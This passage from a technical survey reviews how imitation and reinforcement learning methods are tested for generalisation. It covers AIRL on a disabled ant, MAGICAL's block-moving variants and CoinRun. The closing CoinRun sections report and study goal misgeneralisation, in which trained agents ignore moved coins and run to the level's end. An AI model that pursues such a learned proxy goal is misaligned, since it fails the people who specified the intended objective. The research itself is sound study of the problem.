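In the maze, state-only AIRL scored within 0.4 points of training on the true reward. The rewards that depended on the action encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the disabled ant, state-only AIRL scored roughly halfway between the failing methods and training on the true reward. Under the new policy, the ant turned its body to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. The other methods didn't move the ant forwards at all.

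GAIL's failure is weak evidence about learned rewards, because its policy could not train with the new body, while AIRL's policies could. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, AIRL's reward transferred zero-shot but its policy did not. Comparing the two AIRL rows is fairer, because only the input to the reward differs. Restricting that input raised the ant's score from −41.4 to 130.3. The GAN-GCL rows are also weak evidence about whether a reward has absorbed the physics of the demonstrations, because that method did badly even without a change of setting, scoring 460.6 on an ordinary ant benchmark where the expert scored 1,537.9.

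A researcher who chose a method by its scores on the unaltered tasks would have rejected state-only AIRL, the only method that worked on the disabled ant. On the unaltered ant benchmark, GAIL scored 1,358.7, AIRL with a state-and-action reward 1,238.6 and state-only AIRL 1,089.3. On HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, about half of what either of the others achieved. Fu and colleagues remark that the unaltered tasks could be seen as "testing on the training set".

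Other results suggest that AIRL's success may not extend far. Gleave and Habryka ran it on multi-task versions of common simulated-robot tasks and found that it performed poorly even with ample demonstrations. They suspect the cause is that several quite different ways of acting can be optimal in these tasks.

Toyer and colleagues object to the disabled ant for a different reason. The goal in such tasks is trivial, usually just to run forwards, so a learner that assumed "go forwards" for every simulated body would pass without inferring anything from the demonstrations. Such tasks also allow few distinct variants. An experimenter can damage the body or change the ground, but there are no objects whose colour, shape or number might matter to the goal. They designed MAGICAL's block-moving tasks to vary in many such ways.

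### Rearranged gridworlds

The SpriteWorld tasks in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) gave the learner more to infer. The agent moves over a map of terrain tiles and three small pictures, or sprites, drawn from a set of 100. One sprite is the goal and the other two are obstacles, and the agent should also prefer some terrain, such as dirt, to grass. The learner sees one or a few demonstrations on one map and must produce a reward function that maps image pixels to numbers. Xu and colleagues then rearrange the same objects and test the reward on the new map, a step they consider critical for catching a reward that has only memorised the demonstrated path.

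The MandRIL method first trains on many other tasks to find a starting point from which a few updates on new demonstrations yield a good reward. It did about as well on the rearranged maps as on the original ones, even with fewer than ten demonstrations. The alternatives overfitted with fewer than ten demonstrations, and some scored well on the demonstrated maps but poorly on the new ones. A reward trained from scratch on the new task alone matched MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations, so the overfitting came partly from a shortage of data.

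Toyer and colleagues also list Gleave and Habryka's gridworld among the benchmarks that distinguish demonstration from execution environments, but that study's main experiment tests transfer between goals. Its 9×9 grid contains dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, and its three reward functions differ only in the value of the two metals. Given 1,000 demonstrations for each of the other two rewards, the multi-task method needed only two demonstrations for the third reward to reach near-optimal behaviour in all five runs. An ordinary single-task method needed 50 or more even in its best run. The algorithm learned a separate number for each cell, so its reward would be useless if the lava were moved. A reward computed from pixels, like Xu and colleagues', might recognise lava in a new place.

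### Which settings identify a reward

AIRL deals with the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends on the state alone. Another solution is to record demonstrations in more than one setting. For a maximum entropy demonstrator (with the scale of the noise fixed), the reward satisfies

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Demonstrations give π, but V is unknown and has one value per state. If the same demonstrator also acts under different dynamics, the same r must satisfy a second equation of this form, with a new π and a new V. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Adding the same constant to the reward everywhere doesn't change behaviour, so at most 2|S| − 1 of these equations can be independent. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement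 Learning* (2022) proves that this number is necessary and sufficient to recover r up to a constant. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two environments are typically enough.

The three-state example is an exception because its four state-action pairs give only four equations, and the condition requires five. Demonstrations from before and after the swap would show that A is better than B, since the demonstrator would change actions to keep reaching A. But the agent alternates between S and the other two states in both versions, so the second setting does not differ in the way needed to determine the value of being at S relative to A and B.

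Two papers address the choice of demonstration setting. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the direction of transfer can matter. In its example, teaching in one environment recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failure in the first. The results differ because the features of possible trajectories vary more widely in one environment than in the other. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms for choosing which of a fixed set of available dynamics to request demonstrations in, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

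These results assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model or something close to it, which human demonstrators may not do. They still help in interpreting a low score in an altered setting. As with Labyrinth's fixed goal corner, demonstrations from one maze can't show whether the aim is to take the left-hand path or to reach the target. To make the goal clear, a benchmark designer could record some of the demonstrations in a second maze with a different opening and keep a third maze for the test.

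## MAGICAL: one demonstration setting and seven kinds of test variant

The disabled-ant and altered-maze experiments each tested a single change, chosen to suit one method. Toyer and colleagues wanted a standard set of changes, and tasks whose goals are harder to guess than "run forwards". In MAGICAL, a person demonstrates each task in one setting. The learner must then achieve the same goal in up to seven kinds of altered setting, most of which change one property.

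### Tasks, variants and scores

A MAGICAL task has a scoring function S, a demonstration variant and a set of test variants. S takes a complete episode and returns a number from 0 to 1, where a robot that does nothing scores 0 and a perfect demonstrator scores 1. Unlike a reward function, S doesn't have to assign credit step by step. In all eight tasks, the score depends on where things are at the end of the episode.

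Each variant is a triple v = (p₀, p_ρ, H), where H is the horizon. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws the starting state from p₀, including the position, shape and colour of every object. It also draws the dynamics parameters ρ, such as friction and motor strength, from p_ρ. The agent can't observe ρ.

In the demonstration variant, p₀ allows only one starting state, so every recording and every rollout begins with the same picture. This is narrower than in MountainCar, where the car can start anywhere within a short strip. A learner tested in the demonstration variant already has several complete solutions to the problem, which is what Toyer and colleagues mean by "training on the test set". The overlap is part of the test's design, and they object to it because an algorithm can score well by exploiting features that may be absent where someone later uses the algorithm.

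Every episode runs for a fixed length, which is the same for all variants of a task. If episodes ended when the robot succeeded, their length would reveal information about the goal. Early stopping could also distort the results of a method that trains on a reward it has inferred. The robot would gain by delaying success if that reward were positive at every step, or by ending the episode quickly if it were negative, regardless of what the method had learned about the task.

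The world is a flat square workspace, seen from above. A small robot with a gripper drives around and pushes blocks, which are squares, pentagons, stars or circles in one of four colours. The workspace can also contain goal regions, coloured rectangles that the robot can drive over but not move. Eight times a second, the robot chooses one of 18 actions, which combine driving, turning and gripping. It sees the last four camera frames, which cover about half a second.

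| Task | Steps | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | 80 | Push the only block from the lower right corner to the upper left | 1 near the corner, falling to 0 with distance |
| MoveToRegion | 40 | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 1 or 0 |
| MatchRegions | 120 | Push all blocks of the region's colour, and no others, into the region | Share of the right blocks inside, less a penalty for wrong ones |
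| MakeLine | 180 | Arrange all the blocks in a line | 1, or 0.5 with one block out of line, otherwise 0 |
| FindDupe | 100 | Find a duplicate of the block in the region and push it in too | 1, less a penalty for wrong blocks; 0 if the original leaves |
| FixColour | 60 | Push out the one block whose colour differs from its region's | 1 or 0 |
| ClusterColour | 320 | Sort the blocks into groups by colour | 0 up to half the blocks, then rising to 1 |
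| ClusterShape | 320 | Sort the blocks into groups by shape | The same |

The test variants alter these tasks in the following ways.

| Variant | Change | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Small shifts and turns, up to 5% of the possible range | The policy has memorised movements |
| Layout | Random positions and angles, and new region sizes | The policy depends on where things were |
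| Colour | New colours | The policy depends on irrelevant colours, or fails to follow relevant ones |
| Shape | New block shapes | The same, for shape |
| CountPlus | A new number of blocks, with new positions, colours and shapes | The policy can't handle larger or smaller problems, or fails for one of the reasons above |
| Dynamics | Slightly different friction and motor force | The movements suit only one set of physics |
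| All | Every change the task allows, together | Any of these |

CountPlus randomises layout, colour, shape and number together, according to the software's documentation page, *Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms (MAGICAL)* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020), although Toyer and colleagues present each variant as a test of one distinct axis. A policy that fails on Layout will fail on CountPlus too, whether or not it can cope with an extra block. Isolating the effect of number would require a variant that randomises everything else but keeps the number fixed, and the benchmark has none.

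### When the demonstrations reveal the goal

Labyrinth's zero scores with a moved goal were hard to interpret because every demonstration ended in the same corner. Toyer and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by requiring that a human who watches a handful of demonstrations should be able to infer the goal well enough to solve the test variants. They recorded 25 demonstrations of each task and deliberately varied the strategy. In ClusterColour, for example, they put the groups in different places and built them in different orders, so the demonstrations suggest that no colour has to go in a particular spot.

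MAGICAL omits variants that would leave the goal unclear. In MoveToCorner, the demonstrator always pushes the block from the lower right to the upper left. The recordings fit both "push it to the upper left corner" and "push it to the opposite corner", which would require different movements if a Layout variant started the block in the lower left corner. The block therefore starts near the lower right in every variant, and the task has no Layout variant. It has no CountPlus variant either, because a second block would make it unclear which one to push. For a similar reason, MatchRegions keeps a single goal region even when the number of blocks changes. MAGICAL also omits variants in which a robot that did nothing would often succeed.

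The rule relies on what a person would infer, which is more than the recordings establish. In MoveToCorner, as in the red-block example, the recordings fit "push blocks of this colour" just as well as "push the block". A person prefers the second because of what they already know about people and blocks. A network that starts from random weights lacks this knowledge. Toyer and colleagues accept this, and expect learners to need more information about the demonstrator's goal than demonstrations of a single task provide. A low Colour score on this task therefore means that the learner lacks a human-like assumption, not that it overlooked evidence. They cite a study in which 14-month-old infants imitated actions they had seen performed on objects even when the objects' colour and shape, or the room, had changed, but they report no experiment on whether people can infer the goals of MAGICAL's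 own tasks.

MAGICAL has two other design rules. Tasks should share skills, such as pushing blocks and recognising colours, so that a learner can use experience from one task in another. Existing methods should also be able to solve every demonstration variant, so that the remaining difficulty lies in generalising. The results show that the second rule was only partly met.

### Cloning and GAIL on the eight tasks

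The main experiment compared behavioural cloning with GAIL, which also appeared in the Labyrinth and ant experiments. The network that GAIL trains to tell the learner from the demonstrator, called the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner, by minimising

−E_π[log D(s, a)] − E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))].

The first average is over the learner's own rollouts and the second is over the demonstrations. The policy π is trained to maximize the same quantity, usually with a small bonus for varied actions. Cloning trains only on the demonstrations, whereas GAIL also trained on a million steps of its own rollouts. GAIL therefore reaches states that the demonstrator never visited and can learn to get back from them.

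For each task, Toyer and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds, each time on 10 of the 25 demonstrations. They then ran every trained policy 100 times on each variant. They published averages for five of the eight settings in the table below. The figures for the other three, Dynamics, CountPlus and All, are averages of their results for individual tasks.

| Setting | Tasks included | Cloning | GAIL |
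|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 8 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Dynamics | 8 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Jitter | 8 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Shape | 7 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Colour | 8 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Layout | 7 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CountPlus | 6 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| All | 8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Moving the objects lowered cloning's score far more than any other single change, while GAIL lost about as much to new colours as to new layouts. On the seven tasks with a Layout variant, GAIL averaged 0.22 on Layout and 0.20 on Colour. The generalisation gap for Layout on those tasks is 0.45 for cloning and 0.46 for GAIL. Subtracting the Layout row from the first row gives 0.50 for both methods, but this overstates the gap because the first row also includes MoveToCorner, which has no Layout variant and on which both methods scored at least 0.98.

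Even that comparison includes tasks that the methods never learned. In the demonstration variant of ClusterColour, cloning scored 0.16 and GAIL 0.12. Neither method reached 0.5 on ClusterShape or MakeLine. The near-zero Layout scores on the two clustering tasks therefore mostly reflect underfitting, as do many of the Labyrinth results. Stronger evidence comes from the four tasks that GAIL did learn and that have a Layout variant: MoveToRegion, MatchRegions, FindDupe and FixColour. GAIL's average score on these tasks fell from 0.98 in the demonstration variant to 0.34 in the Layout variant.

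Colour changes hurt both methods more than shape changes, which surprised Toyer and colleagues. When a block had an unfamiliar colour, the robot often froze or drove the wrong way, much like the red-chasing policy in the block-pushing example. It could usually reach and push blocks of unfamiliar shapes. The Colour average combines tasks that test different abilities. In MoveToCorner, the robot should ignore the new colour, but in MatchRegions it has to respond by collecting different blocks. GAIL scored 0.78 on MoveToCorner and 0.31 on MatchRegions.

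The published averages have large standard deviations, such as 0.64 ± 0.29 for cloning in the demonstration variant, largely because they pool scores from eight tasks of differing difficulty. Cloning's averages on single tasks range from 0.16 to 0.98. The variance of those eight averages is about 0.075, while the variance between repeated runs of the same task averages only about 0.008. These add up to 0.083, whose square root is 0.29. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Toyer and colleagues' paper, complained of a "huge level of noise", but about nine tenths of this variance comes from differences between tasks. A comparison of methods on one task is therefore much more precise than the pooled figure suggests.

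### Reading one profile

A profile is all of one method's scores on one task. This is GAIL's profile on FixColour, where the robot has to find the one block that doesn't match its region and push it out.

| Demonstration | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape | CountPlus | Dynamics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The policy scores well with new shapes, new physics and small shifts, and poorly with new colours or positions, but the high scores are weaker evidence of generalisation than they appear. The Shape and Dynamics variants leave the mismatched block where it was in the recordings, so a policy that always clears the same spot will pass both without looking at colour. In the Colour variant, the mismatched block can be in a different region. If there were four regions and each was equally likely to hold it, the same policy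 would succeed a quarter of the time.

Toyer and colleagues saw almost exactly this behaviour in the rollouts, with the robot driving forwards in a similar arc wherever it started. The Shape score of 0.97 should therefore be read with the same caution as the replay policy's perfect score on the blue block. The five runs also behaved alike. Their Colour scores had a standard deviation of 0.04, about what chance alone would produce in 100 win-or-lose rollouts, since √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.043.

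The CountPlus and All scores add little to this profile. For a task that allows every variant, All is CountPlus with altered physics, which hardly affected GAIL's performance. The two scores are nearly equal on all six tasks that have both. The separate scores give little reason to think that the policy has learned to find mismatched colours at all, whereas an average over the seven test variants, 0.53, might suggest that it has half learned to do so.

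### The effect of viewpoint

By default, MAGICAL uses an egocentric view, in which the camera follows the robot so that its position and orientation in the image stay the same. The alternative is an allocentric view, in which the camera stays fixed above the workspace. For GAIL on MoveToRegion, the choice of view had a very large effect on scores for two of the test variants, even though it did not affect the demonstration score.

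| View | Demonstration | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Dynamics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Allocentric | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Toyer and colleagues explain the Layout scores by how the robots behaved in the rollouts. The egocentric robot tended to turn until the region was in the middle of its view and then drive forwards, which works wherever the region is. When the researchers moved the region, the allocentric robot often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner.

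They take this as support for the egocentric view, and the evidence is strong for changes in position. Averaged over the tasks with a Layout variant, the allocentric view cut GAIL's score from 0.22 to 0.03. The Colour scores favour the allocentric view, which they don't discuss. A robot that steers by the region in its view may not recognise it in a new colour, whereas a robot that has learned to drive to a fixed place doesn't need to, which would explain the allocentric score of 0.95. An evaluator with only the demonstration variant would have found no difference between the two policies, and with only the Layout or only the Colour variant would have judged one of them plainly better.

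### Augmentation and training on several tasks

Data augmentation means altering the training images at random so that a network doesn't rely on incidental details. Here the alterations were noise, slight hue changes, shifts of up to 5 per cent of the image and rotations of up to 5 degrees. Without them, cloning's average score fell from 0.64 to 0.55 in the demonstration variant and from 0.56 to 0.37 on Jitter, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 on Layout. Nearly all the benefit came from the shifts and rotations, which teach the policy to handle small displacements like those in Jitter. The hue changes did little to help the policy handle new colours, perhaps because they moved each colour at most 9 degrees around the colour wheel, far less than the distance from red to blue.

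On FindDupe, augmentation showed no benefit in the demonstration setting. Cloning scored 0.94 without it and 0.89 with it, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On the task's Jitter variant, cloning scored 0.38 without augmentation and 0.76 with it.

Toyer and colleagues also trained one network on all eight tasks, with a separate final layer for each. They hoped that exposure to more colours and shapes would help the network generalise. Joint training raised cloning's demonstration score on FixColour from 0.62 to 0.76, but in most cases it made no difference or hurt performance. On the Colour variant of FindDupe, cloning's score fell from 0.60 to 0.31. They suggest that the network may have used colour to identify the task.

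The experiment isn't a fair test of that idea. The joint runs used the same batch size and settings as the single-task runs and divided each batch evenly between the tasks, so each task supplied only an eighth of the examples in a batch. GAIL's average in the demonstration variant fell from 0.72 to 0.37. Such a large drop on the demonstrated tasks themselves is at least as likely to come from too little training as from poor transfer between tasks.

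### What the reviewers disputed

The reviewer who had complained about noise also raised the most fundamental objection. Standard imitation learning, this reviewer wrote, assumes that the test dynamics exactly match those under which the expert acted. Cloning and GAIL make that assumption, so "of course" they fail when it is false. In the reviewer's view, Toyer and colleagues had claimed to test imitation learning but had tested robust imitation learning.

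The published paper adopted the reviewer's term and defines robust imitation learning as generalising the intent behind a few demonstrations from one training environment to other, possibly very different environments. It thanks the reviewers for clarifying the distinction. Given this distinction, GAIL's low score of 0.22 on Layout doesn't show that GAIL fails at the problem its inventors set themselves, which was to match the demonstrator in the demonstrator's own setting.

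The objection doesn't show that the results were a foregone conclusion. It concerns changed dynamics, but the methods lost least on the Dynamics variant, about 0.04 for cloning and 0.03 for GAIL, though those changes were deliberately subtle. They lost far more on the Layout variant, which keeps the physics the same and changes only the starting state. The objection can be extended to starting states, since cloning's error bound, for instance, covers only states that the demonstrator visits. But the extended objection shows only that a method has no guarantee in a new setting. It gives no basis for predicting that shape will matter less than colour, or that moving the camera will replace one weakness with another. It also doesn't address whether people who use imitation learning need robustness, a point on which the reviewer agreed with Toyer and colleagues.

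The same reviewer asked for more algorithms, as evidence that the benchmark ranks them sensibly. The published paper adds two. One is a variant of GAIL with a different measure of how far the learner's behaviour is from the demonstrator's; it averaged 0.42 in the demonstration variant and 0.14 on Layout. The other, an older method called apprenticeship learning, failed on nearly every task. These results give little evidence about ranking by generalisation, because neither algorithm learned the demonstrated tasks as well as plain cloning did. The reviewer raised the paper's score but still found the case for the benchmark too weak. A single ranking may be the wrong goal, since GAIL beats cloning on Layout and loses to it on Colour. The reviewer had allowed for an ordering with several dimensions, which the profiles provide.

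Another reviewer doubted that success with coloured blocks would carry over to the household chores the paper mentions, and thought existing methods shouldn't be able to solve a new benchmark. The second objection was based on a misreading, since only the demonstration variants were supposed to be solvable, and the reviewer withdrew it. The doubt about artificial tasks is fair, and the paper doesn't answer it. A third reviewer pointed out that MAGICAL has no obvious place for methods such as DAgger, which query the demonstrator during training.

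### No variants for validation

Toyer and colleagues held out no demonstrations for validation and judged every policy by its scores on the test variants. They tuned cloning by hand until its training error levelled off on most tasks. They don't say which scores guided their choices for GAIL.

This creates a problem for anyone developing a new method for MAGICAL, such as someone deciding whether to use augmentation on FindDupe. Scores on the demonstration variant give no reason to use it and, taken at face value, slightly favour leaving it out. Scores on Jitter strongly favour using it, but Jitter is part of the test, and if developers choose a method by its Jitter score, that score is no longer a fair test of the method. Labyrinth avoids this problem because Gavenski and Rodrigues supply separate mazes for training, validation and testing.

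Drawing fresh random layouts for validation would stop a researcher from tuning a method to particular layouts, but the method could still be tuned to layout changes in general. A stricter procedure would choose between methods on some axes, such as Shape and Jitter, and keep others, such as Layout and Colour, for the final score. Toyer and colleagues don't prescribe a division, so two papers that report MAGICAL scores may have tuned their methods on very different axes.

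### Later work with MAGICAL

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) used three of the tasks to study whether a network benefits from learning about images before it learns to act. The learner had five demonstrations of each task and 150,000 steps of random movement in the demonstration variant. Five algorithms pretrained the network on frames from this data. For example, one compressed and reconstructed each image, and another predicted the next frame from the current frame and action. Cloning then started from the pretrained network.

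Across ten tasks from MAGICAL and two other benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that pretraining added little beyond augmentation. It did help on average on MoveToRegion, but their appendix shows that the benefit was uneven.

| Setting | Cloning with augmentation | With pretraining (range over five algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Jitter | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Dynamics | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
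| Colour | 0.54 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Layout | 0.64 | 0.44–0.52 |
| All | 0.28 | 0.42–0.50 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.81–0.83 |

The modest rise in the average combines a large gain on Colour with a clear loss on Layout. The allocentric robot also did better on Colour and worse on Layout. But these policies can't simply be driving to a remembered place, because they still reach the region in about half of the random layouts, compared with 8 per cent for the allocentric robot. The rise on All also suggests a real improvement, since once colour stops causing failures, only the new positions do. Slight changes of hue during pretraining can't explain the gain on Colour, because three of the five algorithms used no augmentation at that stage. If anything, augmenting the images during cloning lowered scores on Colour, where cloning without augmentation or pretraining scored 0.84.

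On MatchRegions, pretraining raised the Colour score from 0.53 to between 0.66 and 0.71, but the Dynamics score fell from 0.66 to between 0.52 and 0.56. The average changed by at most 0.02, which hid both changes. Layout remained at about 0.05 whatever the researchers tried. The conclusion that pretraining adds little is correct for these averages, which weight the demonstration variant the same as each test variant. Someone who expected new colours but no new positions could reasonably conclude that pretraining helps.

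*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) adapts MAGICAL's environment to create X-MAGICAL, which has one task, sweeping three pieces of debris into a zone, and four robot bodies (three sticks of different lengths and a gripper). X-MAGICAL varies the robot's body, which none of MAGICAL's seven variants changes. The body affects behaviour a good deal, with demonstrations taking about 48 steps on average with the long stick and about 111 with the gripper.

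Zakka and colleagues train a network on videos of several bodies to place frames close together when they show the same stage of the task. The reward increases as the current frame gets closer to the average final frame of the demonstrations. They report that this reward also works for robots whose bodies appeared in none of the videos, though each new robot, like the disabled ant, still has to learn its own policy by practising on the reward.

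X-MAGICAL on its own doesn't separate a change of body from a change of surroundings. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) therefore uses two versions of the sweeping task, Standard and Diverse, and tests rewards learned in each version on the other, while also changing the body. In *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023), the learner watches videos of the three sticks and then has to control the gripper, but it also receives 10,000 recorded steps of the gripper, including its actions. The gripper is missing only from the pretraining videos, so the score measures how much those videos help a learner that has already seen its test body in action.

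## CoinRun: new levels that leave the misleading feature in place

Agents that play CoinRun, a simple video game, learn from reward by trial and error, without demonstrations. They matter for imitation learning because researchers have tested them in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some tests use new instances, which are new levels from the program that generated the training levels. Others change something that this program always keeps the same. An agent can solve nearly every new instance and still go wrong when that one thing changes.

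### How many levels are enough

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) because the most common reinforcement-learning benchmarks trained and tested agents in the same environments. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle or a monster ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

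The levels are procedurally generated. A program builds each one from a number called a seed, which determines the length and height of its sections and the number of obstacles. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are 2³² seeds, so a researcher can train an agent on some levels and keep as many others as needed for testing.

Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others with no limit on the number of levels; these agents each saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small network with three convolutional layers and for a deeper one.

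| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks have a generalisation gap of about 33 points. By 16,000 levels, the deeper network's gap has almost disappeared. Much of the narrowing for the small network comes from a falling training score, so the gap alone would exaggerate its progress. With 500 levels, the networks' training scores differ by little more than a point but their scores on new levels differ by nearly ten, so the training scores barely indicate which network generalises better.

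The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a second game, the agent searches mazes up to 25 squares wide and sees only its immediate surroundings. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 per cent of those but only 87 per cent of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes. Labyrinth's 100 training mazes look few by comparison, although they were much smaller and its learners had demonstrations.

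### Equal training scores and added randomness

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found larger differences in performance on new mazes between agents with identical training scores. Their agents moved around a grid, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1. On the simplest type of maze, agents with convolutional networks reached 2.1 in training whether they had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes to practise on. In new mazes, they scored −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. These are averages for the three best agents in each case. Networks without convolutional layers also reached 2.1 in training, but scored lower on new mazes for every number of training mazes, from −0.6 to 1.9.

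Zhang and colleagues then made the training mazes impossible to generalise from by flipping the sign of each object's reward with probability ½. The same object could be good in one maze and bad in the next, so an agent could learn which objects to collect only by memorising individual mazes. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still scored 2.0 in training, but about −0.1 in ordinary new mazes.

Researchers had often tried to detect overfitted agents by testing them in the training environment with added randomness. One technique, sticky actions, makes the environment repeat the agent's previous action with some probability instead of carrying out the new one. Another starts the agent from a random place. These techniques detect programs like the replay policy. For example, sticky actions exposed Brute, a search algorithm that finds good sequences of actions without looking at the screen and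 had outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

Sticky actions and random starts did not expose the agents that had memorised mazes. When Zhang and colleagues applied either or both to the training mazes, agents that did badly in new mazes kept their high scores. A delayed turn or a different starting square leaves the walls and rewards where they were, and the networks could handle such small disturbances without special training. The slightly varied starting states of Hopper and similar tasks may also fail to expose memorisation.

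Randomness can still be useful during training. Cobbe and colleagues found that when agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, taking random actions during that training improved their results on new levels more than the other remedies tried, including dropout and data augmentation. Zhang and colleagues saw a slight benefit from random starts in training, although their agents could still memorise the mazes that had random rewards. To detect overfitting, they recommend separate training and test sets that are "statistically tied", such as two samples from one level generator.

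### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents trained on such levels do when the coin is somewhere else. They trained agents on 100,000 levels of a later version of the game, about six times as many as Cobbe and colleagues' deeper network had needed to nearly close the gap between its training and test performance. The coin was next to the far-right wall in every training level, and in a random place that the agent could reach in the test.

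The agent still dodged monsters and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten random seeds. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

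The test score alone can mislead, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and scored a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be chance over so many levels, but the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could account for it. In one recorded level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from that of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

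The agent might have learned to head for the wall where the coin used to be, rather than to run to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on through it every time. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin during the same training.

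Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from lost skill. For a trajectory τ, which is the record of one episode, they compare

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and gives the probability of the trajectory if an agent is pursuing one of them. The second runs over fixed rules d that map observations to actions without pursuing a reward. The weights η are prior probabilities. They count the behaviour as goal misgeneralisation if the true reward is low but p_agent is, on average, the larger of the two sums. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths leading to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger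 environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is the behaviour itself.

### Moved coins during training

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin placed at random in up to 20 per cent of levels. Moving it in 2 per cent, or about 2,000 levels out of 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. Moving it in more levels reduced this further. The problem had been the lack of levels with the coin away from the end, not the total number of levels.

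The change doesn't always have to be large. According to *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings from related work, an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch coins wherever they were. A similar change was less effective in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted. Much like the Labyrinth policies, an agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner in the test, wherever the cheese was. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location rather than the cheese until the region was quite large.

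One possible explanation is that an agent loses less reward by pursuing the wrong goal in the maze, because it ends up close to the cheese when it heads for the corner and can find it from there. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and stays at the wall gets no reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the cheese-in-the-corner maze and argues for choosing training levels adaptively instead of using a fixed mixture. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. An agent that always heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a method that looks for high regret will tend to find the levels that expose the wrong goal.

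### Why more held-out levels do not help

Suppose one policy fetches the coin and another runs to the right, and they act identically on every level the generator can produce. Then, in Kirk and colleagues' notation, R(π₁, C) = R(π₂, C) for any set C of those levels. Testing on more levels estimates their shared score more precisely but can't distinguish the two policies. Both also have a generalisation gap of zero if the training and test levels come from this generator. Cobbe and colleagues' 98.3 per cent is good evidence that their agent had not merely memorised levels, but no evidence that it was looking for coins, because their coins were also always at the far right.

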